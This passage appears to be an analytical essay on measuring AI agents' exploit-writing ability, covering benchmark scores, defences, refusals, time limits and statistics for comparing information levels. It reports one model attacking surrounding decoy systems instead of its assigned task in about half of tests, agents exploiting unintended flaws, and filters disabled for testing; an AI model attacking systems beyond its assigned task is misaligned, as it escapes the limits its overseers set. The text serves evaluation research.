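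Models that scored nearly the same on crash tests were further apart on ExploitGym. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* argues that older benchmarks, on which scores were close to the maximum, could hide how much better Mythos Preview was than GPT-5.5 at developing exploits. OpenAI's own results show a similar pattern. Its security model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, scored 3.8 percentage points higher than GPT-5.5 on CyberGym and about 13.5 points higher on ExploitGym, according to Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*.

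### When agents exploit a different flaw

Mythos Preview retrieved 69 secrets without using the intended flaw, and GPT-5.5 retrieved 90 that way. Mythos Preview had 31% more intended successes than GPT-5.5, but counting every secret would reduce its lead to 8%. Counting every secret would also rank GLM-5.1 above Claude Opus 4.7, which had more intended successes.

Excluding these runs is right for a test of specific flaws, but the remaining count may understate an agent's ability. An agent that finds an easier way in has no reason to keep working on the assigned flaw, so the run doesn't show whether it could have exploited that flaw. GPT-5.5's 120 successes are therefore a minimum, and it might have succeeded on some of the other 90 if no easier flaws had been available.

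The tester could repair the alternative flaw and start a fresh run. Doing this for all 90 cases would take a lot of work, but a random sample of 20 would give a rough estimate of how many successes the count misses. Telling the agent in advance that only the assigned flaw counts takes less work and is worth doing either way, though an agent may not always know which flaw its exploit relies on.

Diversions can also distort a comparison between information levels. An agent with only an advisory has to read a lot of code and may find something easier to exploit, while an agent with the crash input can go straight to the assigned flaw. Intended successes could rise simply because the agent spends less time elsewhere, even if the crash input didn't remove any obstacle to exploiting the assigned flaw. Reporting both the secrets retrieved and the intended successes at each level would help reveal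 this.

### Standard defences

Wang, Schiller and colleagues reran each model's successful cases with standard defences switched on, including V8's sandbox and randomizing where a program's code and data sit in memory. The table shows successes before and after.

| Domain | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary programs | 107 → 25 | 71 → 10 | 38 → 2 |
| V8 | 38 → 17 | 27 → 3 | 15 → 0 |
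| Linux kernel | 12 → 3 | 22 → 8 | 1 → 1 |
| Total | 157 → 45 | 120 → 21 | 54 → 3 |

The other four models had a total of 38 successes without defences and none with defences. Mythos Preview kept 29% of its successes and GPT-5.5 kept 18%, so the defences widened the gap between the two.

The defences probably caused most of this drop but not all of it. As in CyberBinGym's similar experiment, the researchers reran only successes, some of which would probably have failed on a rerun even with the defences off. If Mythos Preview repeated 70% of its successes with the defences off, for example, it would score about 110, and the defences would account for the fall from 110 to 45. Rerunning a sample of the successes with the defences off would help estimate the actual rate.

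According to the paper, agents still succeeded with defences on in 37 tasks in ordinary programs, 20 in V8 and 12 in the kernel. These figures add together each model's successes, so a flaw that both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 exploited counts twice. The number of different flaws exploited may therefore be lower than the total of 69.

A tester comparing information levels needs a setting where a difference can show up. GPT-5.4 succeeded only three times out of 898 with defences on, so a tester could learn little from those results about whether a crash input or a patch had helped it.

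### Scores since May

Newer models have scored much higher, although the results come from different test conditions.

| Reported in 2026 | Model | ExploitGym score |
|---|---|---|
| May | GPT-5.5 | 13.4% |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview | 17.5% |
| June | GPT-5.5 | 25.95% |
| June | GPT-5.5-Cyber | 39.5% |
| September | Claude Opus 5 | 22.0% |
| September | Claude Fable 5 | 28.4% |
| September | GPT-5.6 Sol | 30.3% |
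| September | Claude Fable 5.1 | 30.4% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 42.4% |

The June and September figures come from OpenAI. Its scores for the two Fable models are for Mythos, a version of Fable with fewer safeguards.

GPT-5.5 appears twice, and its score almost doubled in a month. If the June test used all 898 cases, 25.95% is 233 successes, well above the 120 intended successes in the May paper but fairly close to the 210 secrets. OpenAI may have counted secrets retrieved through any flaw, or it may have allowed more time or reasoning. A difference of almost 13 points between two results for the same model is a reason not to read much into similar differences between models.

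Time limits are a particular problem because scores can depend on how fast a model runs. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that its models score higher on ExploitGym when they use more reasoning, which takes time. OpenAI ran those tests on an experimental service faster than its public one. It acknowledges that some runs that met the two-hour or six-hour limit would have exceeded it at the public service's speed. For the September results, OpenAI removed the six-hour limit for Astra and Sol, though it believes this made little difference because both models are fast.

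Turn limits can also distort scores. On OpenAI's newer set of 20 V8 flaws, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5% under ExploitBench's 300-turn limit and 11.5% at similar settings when it hit fewer limits. Using the same limit for every model doesn't solve this if the limit stops some models mid-task but not others.

### The second stage of the Firefox study

Xiao and colleagues tested exploit writing separately, after their models had produced crash inputs for Firefox. Each model had three runs per flaw, starting from a crash input and using up to three million tokens. To succeed, an exploit had to read a random secret from a file that JavaScript can't normally reach, and it had to work on the vulnerable build but fail on the patched one.

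Claude Mythos Preview exploited eight flaws, Opus 4.8 exploited two, and Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 exploited one each. The other two models exploited none. Mythos Preview finished its first exploit in just under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours, including the time spent producing the crash inputs.

The models may not have attempted the same flaws. Xiao and colleagues used the crash input from the fastest successful run and calculated total times by adding each model's own fastest crash time to its exploit time. This suggests each model started from its own crash inputs. If so, Mythos Preview attempted 14 flaws and Opus 4.8 attempted 11, for success rates of 57% and 18%.

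The different case sets can't explain the whole gap, because Opus 4.8 would have reached only five even if it had exploited three more flaws. But the crash inputs may also have differed in quality, since one from a model that understood the flaw could be simpler and easier to build on. The test would then partly measure the first stage again. To isolate exploit engineering, a test should give every model the same crash input for each flaw, preferably one that none of them produced.

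As in the crash stage, the patched-build check could accept an exploit for one flaw as an exploit for another. Xiao and colleagues used an AI agent and manual inspection to remove duplicates, which makes the count of eight more credible.

Mythos Preview scored 57% in the Firefox study but only 21% on ExploitGym's V8 cases, although both tests involve JavaScript engines. In the Firefox study, it had three runs per flaw. Mozilla had treated those flaws as security problems, and the model had probably already triggered them itself. Many of ExploitGym's V8 flaws came from a fuzzer, and some may be useless to an attacker. The chance of turning a crash into an exploit therefore depends heavily on which crashes the tester includes.

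### Refusals and early abandonment

Some failures happen because the agent refuses the task instead of seriously attempting it. ExploitGym used special access programs that switch off the filters on deployed models, but training can still make a model refuse. GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks and GLM-5.1 refused 23. Leaving out the refusals would raise GPT-5.4's success rate only from 6.0% to 6.3%.

The filters have a much larger effect. With OpenAI's default filters on, GPT-5.5 made no progress towards an exploit on any task, and in 88.2% of cases the filters stopped it before it had run any tools. Without the filters, it exploited 120 flaws, but a tester using the ordinary public service would have scored it zero.

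Giving up early is harder to classify. Claude Opus 4.7 exploited seven flaws, fewer than half as many as the older Opus 4.6, and averaged 14 minutes per task, compared with 67 minutes for Opus 4.6. In the records, Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often stopped after deciding that the flaw wasn't exploitable.

If most of the flaws can't be exploited, quitting early was often correct. It also saved money. The estimated cost of the whole benchmark, divided by the number of successes, was about $440 for Opus 4.7 and $1,300 for Opus 4.6. A company deciding which flaws to fix first might prefer the model that quits early, as long as its judgement is reliable.

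Testers could partly check that judgement against ExploitGym's existing records. If Opus 4.7 called a flaw unexploitable and another agent exploited it under the same conditions, Opus 4.7 was wrong. Counting these cases would show how many of its failures came from misjudging what a flaw allows. Testers could also tell the model that an exploit exists and see whether it then succeeds. Because this is extra information, they would have to give it to every model and report those results separately.

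### The attainable maximum

A low exploit score is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the flaws are exploitable. The overall score is

score = share of flaws that are exploitable × success rate on those flaws.

An agent could score 20% by exploiting a fifth of the flaws in a set where all of them are exploitable, or by exploiting four-fifths of the exploitable flaws in a set where only a quarter are. The maximum score is 100% in the first case but only 25% in the second, so the second agent has much less room to improve.

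Wang, Schiller and colleagues acknowledge that some of ExploitGym's flaws may be impossible to exploit and that they do not have a known exploit for every task. The number of flaws exploited by at least one model is a minimum for how many are exploitable. The overlaps they report imply that the seven models together exploited 190 different flaws within two hours. Adding the six-hour runs raised the total to 239, or 27% of the benchmark. Mythos Preview's 157 successes were therefore at most 66% of the exploitable flaws.

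GPT-6 Astra's result lowers that limit considerably. Its score of 42.4% would be about 381 of the 898 flaws. If OpenAI counted only intended flaws and kept the defences off, at least that many are exploitable, so Mythos Preview had exploited at most 41% of the exploitable flaws in May. The number of flaws that agents can exploit will keep rising as they improve, so it shouldn't serve as a fixed denominator.

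Labelling flaws as impossible has the same weakness. OpenAI used some of the hardest or seemingly impossible ExploitGym tasks to test whether models would attack surrounding systems instead of solving the assigned task. It reports that Astra made no such attempts and solved some of the tasks legitimately, while GPT-5.6 Sol went after the decoy targets in about half of the tests. Tasks that may have no solution can therefore encourage an agent to look for forbidden routes, which is another reason to keep them out of an ordinary skill test.

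The highest achievable score is even less certain for newer sets of flaws, because fewer people have tried to exploit them. OpenAI warns that some of the 20 recent V8 flaws may not permit code execution under its test's rules. Astra's 39.0% on that set could therefore be a moderate result or close to the best possible. Comparing it directly with the 100% on ExploitBench exaggerates the drop if the newer set has a lower maximum.

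Unexploitable flaws also shrink the measured differences between information levels. If a quarter of the flaws are exploitable and seeing the patch raises an agent's success rate on those from 40% to 60%, the score on the whole set rises only from 10% to 15%. The tester does four times as many runs as necessary, and the smaller gain is much harder to distinguish from chance.

The most reliable denominator for a success rate is a set of flaws with working reference exploits. ExploitGym already contains some, because its KernelCTF cases come with full exploits that the agents never see. The tester would run each reference exploit in the benchmark's environment, with the same defences and restrictions that the agents face, and keep only the flaws for which it still works. An agent that failed on one of those flaws would then have failed at something known to be possible, though perhaps not within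 two hours.

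## Inferring separate skills from success at each level

Suppose an agent exploits 12% of a set of flaws from the advisory alone, 24% when it also knows where each flaw is, and 40% when it starts from a crash input with a full explanation of the cause. The agent does better with more information, but to tell which skill it lacks, the tester needs a model of how separate skills combine into one success rate.

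### A three-step model

The simplest model treats an exploit as three steps in a row:

- The agent locates the flaw, with probability L.
- Knowing the location, it works out the cause and triggers the flaw, with probability R.
- Starting from a crash that it understands, it builds the exploit, with probability E.

Each level of information spares the agent one more step:

| Information given | Steps left | Probability of an exploit | Invented score |
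|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory | All three | L × R × E | 12% |
| Location added | Explain and trigger, then exploit | R × E | 24% |
| Explained crash input | Exploit | E | 40% |

Dividing each score by the next level's score gives L = 12 ÷ 24 = 0.5 and R = 24 ÷ 40 = 0.6, and E is the last score, 0.4. On these figures, exploit engineering is the agent's weakest skill, though not by much. R covers both root-cause analysis and building an input, so separating the two would require another level, such as one that explains the cause but doesn't provide an input.

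Subtracting the scores instead of dividing them can mislead. Knowing the location raises the score by R × E × (1 − L), which is 12 points here. If the agent were ten times worse at exploit engineering (E = 0.04), the gain would shrink to 1.2 points, even though the agent would be no better at finding flaws. With exploits that rare, random variation would make the ratio unreliable too, so it would be better to compare crash rates, which don't depend on E.

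### What the model assumes

The division gives the right answer only if all of these are true:

1. Every exploit goes through all three steps in order.
2. Each material completes its own step and has no effect on the others.
3. An agent does as well from a supplied starting point as from one it reached by itself.
4. No hidden factor makes several steps succeed or fail together in the same run.
5. Flaws that are harder to find are neither harder nor easier to exploit.
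6. The information is accurate, and the agent exploits the flaw it describes.
7. The cases, model, tools, budget and success check are the same at every level.

Agents don't always follow the order. Wijayadi and colleagues report that Codex exploited 20 programs in CyberBinGym's main test but had a valid crash input for only 18 of them.

Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, show how much such detours can matter. They tested a method that uses the same kind of probabilities to predict how often an agent will complete a long task. The tester starts the agent at each milestone, measures how often it reaches the next one, and multiplies the results. When a full run had to pass every milestone in order, the real success rate fell within the prediction's margin of error for all but one task. When only the final answer counted,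 the real rate fell outside that margin for seven of ten tasks, and the predictions were consistently too low because agents had other routes to the answer.

Exploitation tests grade the outcome, so an agent that sometimes triggers a flaw without locating it, perhaps by fuzzing, will have an advisory score higher than L × R × E. The calculated L will then be too high.

The third assumption is hard to check. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) call a similar condition the transport assumption in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*. It requires that success rates measured from prepared starting points also limit what the agent can do from the points it reaches by itself. They note that running the agent from prepared points doesn't test this. An agent that has found a flaw unaided has also read the code around it, which may help with the exploit, but it has less time left and may have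 picked up wrong ideas.

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues also give an example of a hidden factor. If two steps both succeed exactly when a condition with probability r holds, the agent completes both with probability r, not r². Suppose an agent sets up its tools properly in 40% of its runs, and every step succeeds in those runs and fails in the rest. It will exploit 40% of the flaws at every level, so the ratios will give L = 1, although the agent finds the flaw in only 40% of its runs.

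### When flaws differ in difficulty

The fifth assumption can fail even if the agent follows the three steps perfectly. Take a set in which half the flaws are easy to find and exploit and half are hard, and let R = 1 to keep the arithmetic simple:

| Flaws | L | E | Advisory | Location given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy half | 0.9 | 0.7 | 63% | 70% |
| Hard half | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1% | 10% |
| Whole set | 0.5 on average | 0.4 on average | 32% | 40% |

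The ratio gives L = 32 ÷ 40 = 0.8, but the agent finds only half the flaws. The ratio is too high because it weights each flaw by how often the agent would exploit it if it knew the location, so the easy half counts for most of the result.

The figure of 0.8 means that the agent achieves 80% as many exploits without the location as with it, not that it has an 80% chance of finding a flaw. Someone deciding whether to publish the location would still want to know this figure.

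The error can also go the other way. If the two values of E are swapped, so that the flaws that are easy to find are hard to exploit, the average skills stay the same, but the scores become 8% and 40%, and their ratio gives L = 0.2. Codex's exploit rate in CyberBinGym was, if anything, higher on the more complex tasks, so flaws in large, complicated programs may not be harder in every respect, and a tester shouldn't assume the direction of the error.

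Psychologists have the same problem with multinomial processing trees, which are models that infer hidden mental steps from how often people give each answer. *On aggregation invariance of multinomial processing tree models* notes that most applications pool the data and assume this gives roughly the right averages. *TreeBUGS*, which presents software for these models, warns that differences between people can bias the estimates and make the error bars too narrow or too wide. Its remedy is a hierarchical model, which in an exploitation test would give each flaw its own L, R and E and estimate how those values vary across the set.

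Estimating them separately for each flaw, without such a model, takes many runs. If an agent exploits a flaw 10% of the time once it knows the location, ten runs have a 35% chance of producing no exploit, which leaves the ratio undefined. Asking the agent where the flaw is and scoring the answer takes fewer runs. In the example, the average score would be 0.5 whatever the agent did afterwards.

### Mixed, wrong or unused information

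A source diff shows the location of a flaw but usually also explains part of the cause. If the diff gives the earlier agent (L = 0.5, R = 0.6, E = 0.4) the location and also raises R to 0.8, the agent exploits 32% of the flaws. A tester who assumes the diff supplies only the location will calculate L = 12 ÷ 32 = 0.375 and R = 32 ÷ 40 = 0.8, underestimating the agent's ability to find flaws and overestimating its ability to understand them.

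A regression test can reveal even more. ExploitBench's patches, some of which include tests, reveal so much about the early steps that Lee and Brumley emphasize what agents achieve after triggering the flaw. This emphasis suits exploit engineering but leaves the earlier steps unmeasured.

Misleading information lowers the score at the level that includes it. In CyberBinGym's 50-task comparison, Codex exploited 12 programs without a description and 10 with one. The same division would give a probability of 12 ÷ 10 = 1.2. Any value above 1 means that chance or a broken assumption is affecting the result. A less obvious error could produce a plausible value such as 0.8, so getting one isn't evidence that the model fits.

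When an agent exploits a different flaw from the one it was given, the run doesn't fit the model as either a success or a failure, so the tester should calculate the ratios both ways.

Very low and very high scores also give poor estimates. If an agent exploits two flaws out of 100 from the advisory and four with the location, L is 0.5, but one more or one fewer success at the advisory level would make it 0.75 or 0.25. If the scores are 96 and 98, the remaining failures may come from faulty cases instead of missing skills. If the agent exploits nothing even from a crash input, L and R can't be estimated from exploit scores.

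### Comparing the same cases at two levels

A matched comparison shows whether a material made a difference at all, and it doesn't depend on the three-step model. Pu and colleagues published the counts needed for one. Two models attempted the same 100 Linux flaws with and without the developers' commit messages:

| Result for a flaw | GPT-5.1 Codex Max | GPT-5.1 Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Success both times | 33 | 29 |
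| Success only with the message | 23 | 18 |
| Success only without the message | 6 | 7 |
| Failure both times | 38 | 46 |

Only the two middle rows can show which level is better. If messages made no difference, a flaw whose result changed would be equally likely to have changed in either direction, like a coin toss. Codex Max's result changed on 29 flaws, and only six of those changes favoured the missing message. McNemar's exact test calculates how often 29 fair coin tosses would split at least that unevenly:

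p = 2 × [C(29,0) + C(29,1) + … + C(29,6)] ÷ 2²⁹ ≈ 0.002,

where C(29,k) is the number of ways to pick k tosses out of 29. For GPT-5.1 Codex, 25 results changed and split 18 to 7, which gives p ≈ 0.04. Treating its 47% and 36% as results from two unrelated sets of flaws would give about 0.11. Matching helps because the flaws that are easy or hard at both levels drop out of the calculation.

GPT-5.1 Codex's p-value of 0.04 is still fairly weak evidence. Pu and colleagues tried four changes with each of the two models, including removing the debugger and simplifying the prompt. If none of the eight comparisons had a real effect and all were independent, there would be a 28% chance of at least one p-value of 0.04 or lower. Codex Max's p-value of 0.002 remains significant after correcting for eight comparisons. GPT-5.1 Codex's result is more believable because its effect is in the same direction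 as Codex Max's.

The exact test is also stricter than it needs to be. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) found in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* that when there is no real difference, the test gives p below 0.05 at most about 3% to 4% of the time, instead of the permitted 5%. They recommend the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the exact split that occurred from the two-sided p-value. The mid-p values for the two models are about 0.001 and 0.03.

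Many of the 23 flaws that Codex Max lost without the message were probably lost by chance, so they don't show that it needed the message. When Pu and colleagues reran it with nothing changed, it lost 11 flaws and gained seven (p ≈ 0.48), so 18 of the 100 results changed by chance alone. The two runs with messages average 54%, which makes the drop without them about 15 points instead of 17.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) compares two samples from the same model as a null test. Graded tests should include a similar check by running at least one level twice.

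### Repeated runs and sample size

A tester with money for more runs can repeat the existing cases or add new ones. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate the two sources of uncertainty. With M cases and N runs per case, the variance of the average success rate is

(τ² + v ÷ N) ÷ M,

where τ² is how much the true success rate varies between cases and v is the average variance of a single run on one case. More runs per case shrink only the second term.

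Suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time on half of the cases and 10% on the other half, so τ² = 0.16 and v = 0.09. The standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, is then:

| Design | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 40 cases, 1 run each | 40 | 7.9 points |
| 40 cases, 5 runs each | 200 | 6.7 points |
| 40 cases, 50 runs each | 2,000 | 6.4 points |
| 200 cases, 1 run each | 200 | 3.5 points |

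Adding new cases, if they exist, is a much better way to estimate success on n-days in general than running the same cases more times. Milletarì and Kundu add that extra runs can't correct an unrepresentative choice of cases. For example, fifty runs on each of 40 image decoders would still provide little evidence about success on kernels.

Repeats are more valuable for comparing levels, because matching removes much of the difference between cases and leaves mostly run-to-run noise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of a benchmark of 164 programming questions on which a model scores about 50%. With one answer per question and no matching, two models have to differ by 11 percentage points to reach p below 0.05. Matching reduces that to eight, and matching plus averaging over many answers reduces it to between two and four. Comparisons between information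 levels may benefit less, since a hint can help far more in some cases than in others, and repeats don't remove that variation.

Treating five runs on each of 60 flaws as 300 independent results can make error bars too narrow. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for comparing evaluations, reports that error bars can be more than three times as wide once the calculation accounts for repeated runs of the same item. The easiest way to avoid this mistake is to average the runs for each flaw at each level, subtract one level's average from the other's, and analyze the 60 differences. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) also recommends comparing results question by question, grouping related results and collecting several answers to each question.

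Fagerland and colleagues roughly estimate how many matched cases a single-run comparison needs. Averaged over a range of conditions, the mid-p test had an 80% chance of detecting a 35-point difference with 24 cases, a 25-point difference with 43, and a 15-point difference with about 104. They warn against planning a study from these averages, because the number needed depends heavily on the success rates. The averages still show that a comparison on 20 tasks is rarely conclusive.

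Estimating a step takes more data than detecting a difference. If the invented scores of 12%, 24% and 40% came from one run on each of 100 flaws, a rough 95% interval would be 0.26 to 0.94 for L and 0.39 to 0.92 for R. Matching should narrow these intervals somewhat, but with 100 flaws the tester still couldn't tell whether finding, understanding or exploiting flaws was the agent's weakest skill.

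### Averages and best-of-k scores

Many benchmarks count a case as solved if any of k attempts succeeds. The three-step model describes a single attempt, so best-of-k scores don't fit it. If every flaw in the invented set is equally difficult, allowing three attempts changes the results like this:

| | Advisory | Location added | Explained crash input | L | R | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempt | 12% | 24% | 40% | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
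| Best of three | 32% | 56% | 78% | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.78 |

Exploit engineering appears to go from the agent's weakest skill to its strongest, though the agent hasn't changed. The distortion would usually be smaller with real flaws because they vary, but testers should calculate the steps between levels from averages.

Best-of-k is still more relevant for an attacker who can try repeatedly and only has to succeed once. In CyberBinGym, a second attempt raised Codex's exploit rate from about 12% to 20%. Every level needs the same number of attempts, whichever score the tester uses.

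### Equal budgets

Giving every level the same time limit breaks the third assumption. If an agent has two hours and spends 80 minutes finding the flaw, it has 40 minutes left for the exploit. If it is given the location, it has nearly the full two hours. The calculated L then includes the effect of the lost time, even if the agent always finds the flaw eventually.

The time limit matters only if agents run into it. In Pu and colleagues' test, GPT-5.1 Codex would have lost only two successes even under a one-hour limit, and Codex Max would have lost none. But Wang, Schiller and colleagues report that in ExploitGym, GPT-5.5 hit the two-hour limit on 36% of the flaws and Claude Mythos Preview on 24%. Results for each level should include the share of flaws on which the agent hit the limit.

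If many runs hit the time limit, the tester can repeat a sample of them with more time. If the advisory score rises towards the score the agent gets when given the flaw's location, the agent is slow at finding flaws. If the advisory score doesn't change, the agent probably can't find them.

Limits on time, tokens and model calls also don't restrict agents equally. CyberBinGym nominally allowed 1,000 calls per run, but a single call can start a long analysis. In one 30-minute Codex run, a decompilation command took almost eight minutes. It's safer to set one kind of limit and record the others.

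### Results from different papers

Dividing an advisory score from one benchmark by a diff score from another can give a misleading ratio. Mythos Preview triggered 83.1% of CyberGym's flaws from a description and 14 of 18 Firefox flaws (78%) from the diff. Dividing the first rate by the second gives L = 1.07, which would suggest that the model did slightly worse when it saw the fix. But the two tests used different flaws, numbers of attempts and success checks.

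Papers don't always report these differences. Le and colleagues compared five benchmarks for AI agents on nine factors that can affect scores, including tools, time limits, network access and removing later versions from the project history. None of the benchmarks dealt with all nine, and some left most of them unaddressed or undocumented. Researchers can use scores from separate papers to choose which comparison to run, but they have to run it with the same agent on the same cases.

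### What to report

Readers can redo most of these calculations if the tester publishes the result of every run with its case and level. A summary should contain at least this:

| Subject | What to report |
|---|---|
| Cases | How many, how the tester chose them, and how many have a working reference exploit |
| Information | Exactly what each level contains, including any commit message, test or fixed build |
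| Runs | Runs per case at each level, with the average and best-of-k scores |
| Budget | Limits on time, tokens and calls, and the share of runs that hit them |
| Outcomes | Correct locations and causes, crashes, exploits of the intended flaw, and all exploits |
| Lost runs | Refusals, early exits and technical failures |
| Comparisons | Cases that changed in each direction, the size of the difference and its uncertainty |
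| Noise | The same counts for two identical sets of runs |

### Diagnosing one agent

The aim is to form a suspicion from the scores and then test it in a way that doesn't depend on the three-step model:

1. Choose flaws with a working reference exploit, and run one level twice to measure the noise.
2. Run the agent with an explained crash input. If it exploits almost nothing, judge the earlier steps by crashes instead of exploits.
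3. Run it on the same flaws with the advisory, then with the exact location added, and then with an explanation of the cause added as well.
4. Compare crashes and exploits case by case, and look for one of the patterns below.
5. Run the direct check for the suspected weakness.

| Suspected weakness | Pattern in the scores | Direct check |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the flaw | Crashes rise sharply with the location | With only the advisory, ask for the file and function before the first crash |
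| Understanding the cause | Crashes rise little with the location but sharply with the explanation | With the location, ask which of several inputs would break the rule |
| Building an input | Crashes stay low even with the explanation | Add a harmless input that reaches the faulty code |
| Exploit engineering | Crashes are common, but exploits stay rare even from an explained crash input | Score partial control, starting every agent from the same crash input |
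| Speed | Many runs hit the limit, especially with little information | Repeat a sample with a longer limit |
| Persistence or willingness | Many failed runs are short, at every level | Read how they ended, then tell the agent that an exploit exists |

The direct checks should cover every case, including those the agent failed at an earlier step. If a tester measured exploit engineering only after the agent had found the flaw unaided, the sample would be mostly easy flaws. With the easy and hard halves described earlier, the agent would appear to exploit 64% of the flaws instead of 40%. *AgentXploit* (2026) describes an exploit-only mode for *AgentXploit-Bench*, a set of 72 flaws in software for AI agents. This mode gives the agent a correct description of the flaw, whether or not it could have found the flaw itself. The benchmark also has modes for analysis alone and for the whole task.

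A direct check may also contradict the ratio. If an agent names the right function for half the flaws but the ratio gives L = 0.8, the flaws it can't find are probably ones it couldn't exploit anyway. Better searching would raise its exploit score only from 32% to 40% in the example.

On CyberBinGym, Claude Opus 5 triggered almost as many flaws as Codex, but on the 22 tasks that at least one agent had exploited, it exploited six and stopped at a crash on 13. This may reflect weaker exploit engineering, or Claude may have given up sooner, since it made far fewer model calls per task (116, against Codex's 286). The existing data can't separate these explanations. A tester could do so by rerunning both agents on those 13 tasks with the same explained crash inputs, telling them that an exploit exists, and requiring them to keep working until the limit. The inputs would have to trigger the flaws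 that the successful agent used, which weren't always the ones the patch fixed.
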